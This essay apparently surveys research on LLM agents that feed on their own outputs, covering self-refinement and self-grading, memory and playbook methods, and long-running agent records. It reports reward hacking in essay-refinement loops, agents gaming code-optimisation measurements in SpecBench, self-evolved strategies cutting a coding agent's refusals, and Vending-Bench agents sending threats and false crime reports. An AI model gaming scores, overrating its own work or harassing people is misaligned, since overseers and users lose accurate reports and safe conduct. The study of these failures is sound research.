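The experimental design probably contributes too. Each conversation had 30 turns, and the software prompted for another reply even when both copies had said goodbye. After several farewells there is little left to say, and an emoji is one of the few sensible replies. The Opus 4 conversations that ended by choice after about seven turns never reached this stage, so some of the strange endings may show what a model writes when it has to keep replying after a conversation is over.

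### A loosely defined character

The last explanation draws on Nostalgebraist's essay *The Void* (2025), which, as Ko and Geiping summarise it, argues that the "assistant" is a fictional character whom developers never fully specified, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. A person's requests normally keep the character in its role. Ko and Geiping suggest that without a person, the character settles into whatever behaviour training reinforced most.

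If so, changing how a developer trains the character should change where the conversations end, even if the experiment stays the same. This happened between Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 generation, when the bliss ending vanished. Alexander's explanation also predicts this, because new training could remove the bias. The two explanations differ more clearly on timing. A small bias needs many turns to grow, whereas a model could take up a new role in its first reply and stay in it. The immediate turn to consciousness looks more like a new role, but gratitude builds up slowly, as a growing bias would.

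Researchers call a model's movement away from its assigned character persona drift. According to Ko and Geiping, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 talked to itself (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, 2024). Baltaji and colleagues (2024) found that telling groups of agents to debate made their personas less stable.

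In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for drift in models' activations, the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. A direction in the space of those numbers can correspond to a trait. The researchers found a direction for the assistant character and saw models drift along it in long conversations. The drift was strongest when users were emotionally vulnerable or the conversation turned to the model's own nature.

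Copies of Opus 4 began discussing their own nature almost immediately, which is one of the situations where Lu and colleagues found the most drift from the assistant character. This could create a feedback loop, in which talk about consciousness moves the model away from that character and the drift leads to more talk about consciousness. Tracking the activations during self-play would show whether the drift comes before or after the spiritual language. Researchers could then hold the activations near their usual assistant values and see whether the copies still ended in bliss.

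The model may also prefer the bliss state and steer towards it. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 its own transcripts, the model described the conversations as joyous and recommended that they continue. Its behavior suggests otherwise, because when its copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part had begun.

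## Agents that grade their own work or rewrite their own instructions

Many agents working on a task grade their own work. The model writes a draft, grades it, and revises it until the grade is high enough. The drafts should improve if the grades are accurate, but if the model overrates its own writing, the grade can rise each round while the draft stays the same or gets worse. An agent that writes its own instructions or memories has a similar problem over a longer period, because it has to judge which of its experiences are worth keeping.

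### Self-Refine, step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the self-grading loop its best-known form. One model does all the work, using a separate prompt for drafting, for feedback and for refining:

1. **Draft.** The model receives the task x and writes a first draft, y(0).
2. **Feedback.** The model receives the task and the latest draft, y(t), and writes comments on it, fb(t).
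3. **Stop or continue.** Software ends the loop after at most four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal such as a high enough score.
4. **Refine.** The model receives the task with all the drafts and feedback so far, and writes the next draft. The loop then returns to the feedback step.

The refining step is therefore

y(t+1) = M(x, y(0), fb(0), …, y(t), fb(t))

where M is the model. The feedback prompt includes examples of comments that identify a specific problem and propose a change. In one case, the model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback pointed out that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be faster, and its next draft used the formula.

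Across seven tasks and three models, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's results varied widely by task:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making code easier to read | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given words in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
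| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving school maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The conversation figures make the improvement look larger than it is because they are shares of wins in direct comparisons and add up to 100, so a revision that made no difference would score about 50. GPT-4 also picked the winners, although Madaan and colleagues report that its preferences correlated fairly well with people's (71%).

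On the task with the given words, the three models' average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then to 46.7 and 49.7. The improvements didn't compound, since each round added roughly half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, the score would level off at about 53.

Some of the gain on that task came from the wording of the prompts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran the task with the original prompts, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they rewrote the initial prompt to state the requirements more fully, the first draft scored 81.8, and revising it with the original feedback prompts lowered the score to 75.1.

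### Revising answers without knowing which are wrong

Self-Refine barely improved maths results because the models rarely detected their own mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

Huang and colleagues measured how much that outside information helped. They let models revise their answers up to twice. In one condition, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

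| Model and test | First answer | Software stops the loop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Guessing could produce much of the improvement in the middle column. Each common-sense question has five options. A program could start with GPT-3.5's first answers and pick at random from the remaining options whenever the software rejects one. Within two more tries, it would fix half of the wrong answers and reach 87.9%, slightly below the model's 89.7%.

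Amplification isn't needed to explain the losses in the last column either. Suppose that in each round the model changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong answers. Starting from 95.5%, accuracy falls to 91.6% after one round and 88.7% after two. GPT-4's measured figures were 91.5% and 89.0%. Constant rates are therefore enough to produce such losses, though other pairs of rates would fit as well. With these rates, accuracy eventually settles at 20/(5 + 20), or 80%, falling if it starts above that level and rising if it starts below. This also explains why revision is riskier for a strong model. At 95% accuracy, a model that corrects half of its wrong answers still becomes less accurate if it changes more than 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

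### Self-bias

A model that can't detect its errors will also tend to grade itself too generously. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true score:

self-bias = (1/n) × Σ (model's score − true score)

For translations, they used a scale from 0 for a perfect text down to −25, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's versions went as follows:

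| Version | Human score | GPT-4's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 | 2 |
| "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 | 11 |

The last version is as wrong as the first, but GPT-4 found no errors in it. If the differences for three other sentences in that round were 0, 3 and −2, the self-bias for the four sentences would be (11 + 0 + 3 − 2)/4 = 3.

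Self-bias is an average, so it can be zero even when a model's errors are lopsided. This happens, for example, when a model overrates one translation by eight points and underrates four others by two points each. Xu and colleagues therefore also report distance skewness, which runs from 0 for errors spread evenly around zero to 1 for a constant error in one direction. The model in this example would score 0.375.

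Six models each translated 100 sentences into English from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then refined their translations over ten rounds. BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference version written in advance, provided an estimate of true quality. GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose over the rounds, but their BLEURT scores did not. A graduate student who scored 50 Yoruba translations per model also found no measurable improvement. Measured against the student's scores, self-bias (how much a model overrates its own work) rose from 8.1 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. More than half of GPT-4's final bias was present from the first draft.

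Xu and colleagues call the rise amplification, but the design of their loop makes some rise likely even without feedback from one round to the next. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the current version, so a model's scores for its accepted translations could not fall. If a translation's quality never changes, and the model's scores are right on average but vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest of eleven such scores will on average be nearly five points too high.

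Another of their experiments supports this explanation. A model translated the same sentence several times independently, without revising, and picked the translation it scored highest. Self-bias still grew with the number of candidates, rising for LLaMA2-7B from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Selecting by a flawed score favours the outputs that the score overrates, whether or not the model has read its earlier attempts.

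The models also overrated text in their own style. When they paraphrased another system's translations, the quality mostly fell, but the models scored the paraphrases as better. Refinement did improve fluency by an automatic measure, so a reader who didn't know the source language might well have preferred the later versions.

Accurate outside feedback reversed the result. Xu and colleagues used a separate program with access to the reference translation to tell the models where the errors were, what type they were and how serious, but not how to fix them. Translation quality then rose over five rounds for all three models tested. In the diabetes example, GPT-4's human score went from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could evidently repair the sentence but needed help finding the errors.

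### When the author and the judge share a history

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested for it with 23 college application essays written by students. For five rounds, one copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human graders then scored every version with the same marking guide, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

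With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. On grammar and punctuation, though, people agreed that the essays kept improving. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but the human scores for its later versions rose too.

Pan and colleagues added a second judge, the same model with the same instructions but without the history of earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came largely from the history rather than simply from the model's taste in essays. If a judge asks for more vivid details and the next draft adds adjectives, the judge may score that draft higher for following its advice.

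The score gap was larger when both roles saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one. When one role saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that whether the roles share the same history matters more than how long it is. This conclusion is less convincing with only 23 essays per setting, because finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another doesn't establish that the two settings differ.

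The translation and essay tests suggest different causes for the rising scores. Xu and colleagues' translation models saw only the latest version and its feedback, so a long shared history can't explain the rise. In Pan and colleagues' test, the scores can't have risen through choosing the highest-scoring essays, because the loop passed on every new essay. An agent that keeps its full transcript and submits its highest-scoring attempt is exposed to both causes.

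### Do thinking models grade themselves better?

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, before thinking models were common. Later work shows that models can correct more of their own reasoning than the early tests suggested. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors partway through the reasoning of a range of open models. The models often recovered before the end of the same reply, even those not trained in long reasoning. Silver and colleagues infer that training for reasoning strengthens an existing ability.

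Catching a mistake partway through a reply is different from judging a finished reply. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, complete but wrong solutions still lowered thinking models' accuracy, though the strongest lost little.

None of this measures whether a thinking model's grades drift upwards. A more direct test would repeat the translation experiment with a thinking model and score each version in both a fresh context and a shared one. For now, the best evidence that thinking models still depend on outside feedback comes from agents that write notes for themselves.

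### Playbooks that shrink

Dynamic Cheatsheet is a method that has a model keep notes on strategies and rewrite them as it works through a series of tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* reports one run on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

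Context collapse of this kind is sudden. It looks more like a rare accident that becomes likely with enough repetition than a fault that grows a little each round. If each full rewrite had a 1% chance of collapsing the notes, the chance of at least one collapse would be 45% after 60 rewrites and 87% after 200. After a collapse, the agent has to relearn the lost strategies because the rewrite has replaced the only copy.

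A slower loss can occur when a model repeatedly improves a prompt. *Agentic Context Engineering* cites work on generating software tests in which successive rewrites kept producing nearly the same generic instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The rewritten prompts also often kept the faults of the originals.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) addresses this problem by preventing the model from rewriting the whole text. ACE stores a playbook as a list of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the model. In one call, the model attempts a task and marks the entries that were useful. In a second call, it draws lessons from the attempt, and in a third it turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary software then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no single call can erase the rest of the list.

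Without ACE, the agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% across two measures of success on the standard AppWorld tasks. ACE raised the average to only 56.9% when the model rewrote the full playbook each time, but to 70.3% with small edits.

They don't solve the problem of judging what to keep. *Agentic Context Engineering* also tested playbooks on two sets of finance questions. FiNER asks for the right label for an item in a financial report, out of 139, and Formula asks for calculations. In these runs, the agent answered each question and then updated its notes, with or without seeing the right answer:

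| Method, with DeepSeek-V3.1 | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, right answers shown | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, no answers shown | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| ACE, right answers shown | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, no answers shown | 67.3% | 78.5% |

Without the correct answers, both methods made the agent worse at FiNER than it was with no notes. ACE still helped with Formula, perhaps because a faulty calculation leaves signs that the model can detect, whereas a wrong label looks much like a right one. On AppWorld, where programs either run or fail, ACE raised the agent's score almost as much without the correct answers (14.8 points) as with them (17.0 points).

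Thinking models also had this problem. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on FiNER fell from 66.6% to 55.8% when it used Dynamic Cheatsheet without being shown answers, a larger drop than DeepSeek's. With ACE, its accuracy rose to 70.5%, so the method mattered as well as the feedback.

When the feedback is good, a playbook can take in many bad entries with little loss of accuracy. In another FiNER test, the model that drew the lessons was instructed to write harmful ones at regular intervals. Accuracy was 78.3% with no sabotage, 76.1% with sabotage at every fifth step, and 66.7% with sabotage at every step. Sabotage at every fifth step would probably have done more damage if each bad entry had led to more bad entries.

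### Agents that follow their stored experiences

Some agents store whole records of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This "experience-following" appeared in agents that queried hospital records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini.

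Copying helps when the stored output is right, so Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what to store. The agent could keep a fixed set of correct examples, add every new record, add only those that a language model approved, or add only those that matched the right answer closely enough:

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
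| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored all their own outputs did worse than agents that stored nothing new, and the difference was clear on hospital records and driving. Storing only the outputs that a model approved nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, so a model's judgement of its own work can be useful. But on driving, it left the agent slightly worse off than storing nothing new.

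To measure how stored errors spread, Xiong and colleagues compared each driving agent with a copy that retrieved the same past situations, but with the correct path instead of the one the agent had chosen. When the agent stored everything, or whatever a model approved, the gap between the two widened over the run. With the strict rule, the gap narrowed and the agent eventually outperformed the copy.

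A widening gap could come from amplification, or simply from a growing share of self-written records. The driving agent began with 180 correct examples. By the end, the agent that stored everything had 2,125 records, more than 90% of them its own work. It would have retrieved more of its own errors over time even if each new record was no worse than the last. Separating the two explanations would require tracking the quality of new records while holding the share of self-written ones fixed.

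The benefit of deleting bad memories also depends on accurate scoring. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when they scored results against the right answer, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model did the scoring.

### Lessons that outlive their use

Agents can also store written lessons drawn from their records. In a study of how faulty lessons might propagate, Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored their records, their lessons, or both. Across three tests and three models, agents succeeded on an average of 53.5% of new tasks with records alone, 49.0% with lessons alone, and 49.3% with both.

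They then built an agent that stores only records, writes advice for the current task when it seems useful, and discards the advice afterwards. It averaged 59.9%. Changing only whether the agent kept its advice gave these results:

| Model and test | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
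| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Llama-4-Scout, the weaker of the two models, lost far more by keeping its advice. It also did worse with ExpeL, an established method that stores general rules. On ALFWorld, it solved 29.3% of the games as a plain ReAct agent and 7.2% with ExpeL, whereas the stronger Gemma-4-31B gained 24 points with ExpeL.

Keeping advice can hurt an agent's performance even if no error is repeated. Advice that suited one task may not suit the next, and as the store grows, the agent is more likely to retrieve something irrelevant. In one test on WebShop, GPT-5.5 checked each lesson before the agent stored it, which raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the agent that normally discards its advice was given the approved lessons, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

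Wang and colleagues also isolated the effect of wrong lessons by having Qwen3-Coder-Next attempt 30 AppWorld tasks with correct written skills, with incorrect ones, or with none. It completed 12 tasks with the correct skills, about seven with none and six with the incorrect ones. The difference of about one task between incorrect skills and none is too small to distinguish from chance. An agent that gets an error message after following a faulty instruction can often find another way to do the task, which limits how far the fault can spread.

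### Self-evolving agents that become less safe

The measures so far count completed tasks, but an agent can complete more tasks while its behaviour worsens in ways nobody is scoring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself.

In one test, researchers had a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds solving ordinary software problems from SWE-bench Verified and writing down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code. Without the strategies in its context, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests. With them, and with the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

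A plausible explanation is that the strategies all describe how to complete a programming task and none describes declining one. But the comparison doesn't establish that the harm built up over the three rounds, because the agent had either no strategies or a full set. One round of notes, or even a long set of programming tips from someone else, might have had the same effect.

In another test, Shao and colleagues examined whether agents repeat shortcuts that had earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each giving the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, calming words had earned good feedback, and the agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breaths. Leading models followed the rewarded pattern against the interests of the user or the business in more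 than 60% of cases, with GPT-5 doing so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often.

These models reason before they answer, but that did not reliably protect them from a misleading memory. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the experiment tests how an agent uses a bad memory, not how often it would form one. They report similar results from full simulated conversations in which the memories built up, but they rely mainly on the handwritten cases because those were easier to control.

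Agents can store programs as well as text. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created or reused tools with security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the longer-term danger that an agent keeps a flawed early tool in its library and continues to retrieve it for similar tasks, including sensitive ones where the flaw matters more.

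### Prompt optimisers with a scored test set

Programs that improve prompts automatically use much the same loop and often succeed. One of the best known is GEPA, which *Agentic Context Engineering* describes and uses for comparison. GEPA runs the current prompt on training tasks, and a model reads the records, diagnoses the errors and proposes a new prompt. GEPA then tests the new prompt on separate validation tasks with known answers. It keeps several of the best-scoring prompts and develops them further, which makes it less likely to get stuck with one mediocre version.

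On tasks that GEPA had not used for training or validation, its prompts raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 46.4% on AppWorld, from 69.1% to 72.5% on the two finance tests, and from 47.8% to 52.2% on writing database queries. They lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on FiNER from 62.5% to 59.4%. The developers of a competing method reported these figures, but the results are broadly favourable to GEPA.

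GEPA keeps a new prompt only if it scores well, and Xu and colleagues' translation loop followed nearly the same rule. But that loop relied on GPT-4's scores, so it could keep a bad translation that GPT-4 rated too highly. GEPA tests prompts on tasks with known answers, where a prompt that merely looks good to the model will fail. Validation took up most of the AppWorld run, using 1,026 of GEPA's 1,455 task attempts.

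Even when prompts are scored against known answers, the best-scoring one may have won by chance. The AppWorld validation set had 57 tasks, so chance would typically move the score of a prompt that succeeds 60% of the time by about six points in either direction. The best of many similar prompts will therefore look better than it is, which may be why some optimised prompts do worse on new tasks. A larger validation set reduces this error, but it doesn't correct a model's bias toward its own style when that model does the grading.

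Loops can also succeed without a validation set. ACE outperformed GEPA on AppWorld without one (59.4% against 46.4%), because each lesson could draw on the right answer or on whether a program had run. Sarukkai and colleagues' ALFWorld agent improved by storing only the runs that the game had marked as successes. These loops use different methods, but in each of them something other than the model's judgment influences what goes back into the context. The evidence is strongest in comparisons that changed only the source of feedback, such as Xiong and colleagues' switch between a model's judgment and the right answer, and the tests of Dynamic Cheatsheet with and without answers.

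In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent uses results from training tasks to revise both the context and the method for building it. This approach needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE to reach a higher accuracy in training. The best contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. A short playbook is therefore a problem when it leaves out something the task requires, not simply because it is short.

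An agent can raise an outside score without doing the real task any better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly rewrite programs and run them to see whether the results improve. In 73.8% of the attempts to optimise code for graphics chips, and in 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems, the agent improved the measurement that guided it, which the computer reported accurately, without improving performance under a more realistic test.

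## Records of agents running for long periods

Most public records of agents running for long periods are transcripts that somebody kept because the agent did something odd, and few come with a count of the ordinary runs. A transcript can show that a false statement stayed in an agent's context for days or that the agent's messages became more extreme. The cause is usually open to dispute, because outside controlled experiments researchers rarely have two runs that differ in only one respect.

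### AutoGPT in 2023

AutoGPT gave many people their first chance to leave an agent loop running by itself. Within weeks, users and journalists reported that it repeatedly attempted the same subtask. These reports were anecdotal, and nobody counted the runs.

Most explanations at the time concerned forgetting. Developers thought AutoGPT lost track of what it had already done, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to its "finite context window". If they were right, the agent repeated steps because its earlier attempts were missing from its context, which is nearly the opposite of amplification. The loops were also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per thousand input tokens, so a hundred repeated calls with 8,000-token prompts cost at least $24, excluding output.

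### A delivery that had not arrived

A simulated business provides much better records. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had agents run a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent emailed suppliers, whose replies GPT-4o wrote, and instructed a second agent to fill the machine. The model received the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each call and could save notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs. One person also tried the task, for five hours. The table shows some of the results:

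| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day the 30,000 tokens filled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

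Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but sold nothing in at least one run. Failed runs usually began when the agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods often arrived later that day, so the second agent reported that there was nothing to stock, a problem the first agent could have solved by waiting a few hours.

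In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that didn't exist. It had misread the rules, expecting the business to fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge as unauthorised. It then emailed the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", an alleged theft of $24 by its own count.

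At each step, the agent treated something it had made up earlier as a fact. The fee was accurate external feedback, from which the agent could have inferred that the business was still open. Because the context already contained the announcement of the closure, the agent interpreted the fee as theft. After that, it mostly stopped using its tools, and the harness kept sending the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The agent replied with mock crime reports and a notice citing the laws of physics. Some of this strangeness may come from software that kept prompting for another reply, as with the copies of a model that had already said goodbye.

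The clearest escalation came from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It checked the inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action. It first set deadlines of 30 days and eventually cut them to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, including $30,500 for the destruction of the business.

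This looks like amplification because the model had its earlier threats in context when it wrote the next one. But the situation could also explain the escalation. The agent was losing $2 a day and getting no satisfactory answer, and a person who wrongly thought a supplier had cheated them might well become angrier too. A better test would be to restart the run from the same day, replacing the old emails with a neutral summary of the dispute. If the next threat were just as extreme, the situation would be enough to explain it.

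Copying is a more likely cause in o3-mini's worst run. After a similar delivery mistake, the model began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't run. It did this for about 1,300 messages, often with almost identical wording, until the run ended. Each attempt added another example of the wrong format to the context, and the harness's standard reply didn't explain the error.

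Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and later began to write about itself as a character in a story. At message 1,081, while still writing the story, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales. Connecting the email's date with its mistake allowed the agent to correct a false belief that had lasted for more than 800 messages.

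### Length, memory and the first mistake

The misreading can be explained without amplification. Several models made it independently, and the simulation made the error easy to make by giving agents a date but no time. Their failure to recover still needs an explanation.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether long inputs caused the failures. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average day on which the 30,000-token history filled up. They conclude that input length alone can't explain the failures. But the low correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which filled its history very late and stopped selling early. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. The higher figure could also be misleading, since a model that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to reach both points later.

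In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history had reached full length, so a growing input can't have been the immediate cause of its decline. GPT-4o mini did worse with a history of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. This is compatible with self-conditioning, but a longer history contains more irrelevant text as well as more of the agent's own mistakes, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

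Removing the daily fee didn't help GPT-4o mini either. With no fee, the agent tended to wait for the next day repeatedly without trying to sell anything. The model had five runs in each condition, and results varied so much between runs that only large differences are informative.

### False goals in Pokémon

Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue* on a public video stream in 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes two complete runs. The first took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. The second used the final version of the harness and took 406.5 hours. The agent finished the game both times, so its failures only delayed it.

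The harness could return the model's text to its context in several ways. It stored the agent's actions and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also maintained a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and criticised the play.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini adopted the goal of finding the Tea several times and spent many hours on it. The initial mistake probably came from training text about the remakes, not from the loop.

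Google's report describes "context poisoning", in which false information about the game enters several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries, and can take a very long time to remove. The agent then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. In one case it planned to walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard elsewhere to move. The second copy of Gemini, meant to catch such errors, sometimes contributed to them. It read the same context, so it had no independent way to check the summaries.

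A false goal can last for a long time without growing. If each summary had a 10% chance of dropping it, about half of all such goals would survive six summaries, or 600 turns. A goal recorded in several places is harder to remove, because an uncorrected copy may put the error back into the next summary. Google's account is good evidence that the false goal persisted, but it doesn't measure whether the goal became more frequent or influential over time.

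For the second run, Zhang told the model to disregard what it knew about the game and play as if new to it. Several of the earlier hallucinations didn't recur. The instruction may not be the only reason, because the harness was now fixed and the model was a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instruction may also have kept the agent from using some useful knowledge.

The report describes two other patterns that resemble feedback. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though the report calls this observation anecdotal. When its Pokémon were weak, the agent repeatedly thought about healing or escaping, and it sometimes stopped using its pathfinding tool. The repeated thoughts may have made its play worse, but a dangerous position in the game could also have caused both the thoughts and the worse play.

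Repeated failure didn't always lead to a permanent loop. On one road, the character got stuck on a tile because the harness was too slow to let it leave. The agent attempted various methods for four hours before it tried flying to another town, which worked.

### Gemini's self-criticism in 2025

In the summer of 2025, users began posting screenshots in which Gemini insulted itself after failing at programming tasks. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes one from June, in which the model called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created. Android Authority reported another case, in which a user asked Gemini to merge old files.

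The most widely shared case came from a Reddit user whose bug Gemini had repeatedly failed to fix. According to PC Gamer, the model called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet and all possible universes. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

That reply has two stages. In the first, each sentence has the same form but names something larger, so the claims escalate. In the second, the same text repeats unchanged. Self-reinforcing repetition would explain the second stage well. The first could be the continuation of a familiar rhetorical pattern, a list whose items get bigger. The theme may have come from training text in which frustrated programmers berate themselves.

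Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August and wrote that the company was working on a fix. Windows Central (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had made updates while it worked on a permanent solution. Kilpatrick's description fits the 86 repetitions, but it doesn't explain why the loop began or why it took the form of self-criticism.

Screenshots can't show how common the behaviour was, because people share the strangest replies. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate, mainly for Gemma, Google's family of open models. The researchers put models under pressure over eight turns and scored the frustration in their replies. More than 70% of the conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached a high level of negative emotion, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.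 Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiralled into self-criticism, but neither it nor Gemini Pro broke down into incoherent text as Gemma did.

Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its own earlier complaints and the continuing pressure may both have contributed, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The large difference between model families suggests that training strongly influences whether such a spiral starts. Long conversations alone don't produce it in most models.

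### Estimates from failed benchmark runs

In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures*, Kunlun Zhu, Zijia Liu and colleagues (2025) published failed runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA, with notes on what went wrong. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants that often take several tools to answer.

Sinha and colleagues read all the annotated runs, looking for descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. Relevant categories included misjudging progress from earlier outputs and blaming a failure on the wrong cause. They estimate that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resemble self-conditioning.

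One WebShop note describes an "endless loop of query reformulation and paging through irrelevant results". An ALFWorld note traces a run's failure to an early memory entry that left out which objects the agent had visited. According to the annotator, later entries followed this precedent and omitted the same details. The ALFWorld case is closer to self-conditioning, because a fault in one piece of the agent's text seems to have spread to the next. In the WebShop case, the shop's search engine may just have kept returning poor results.

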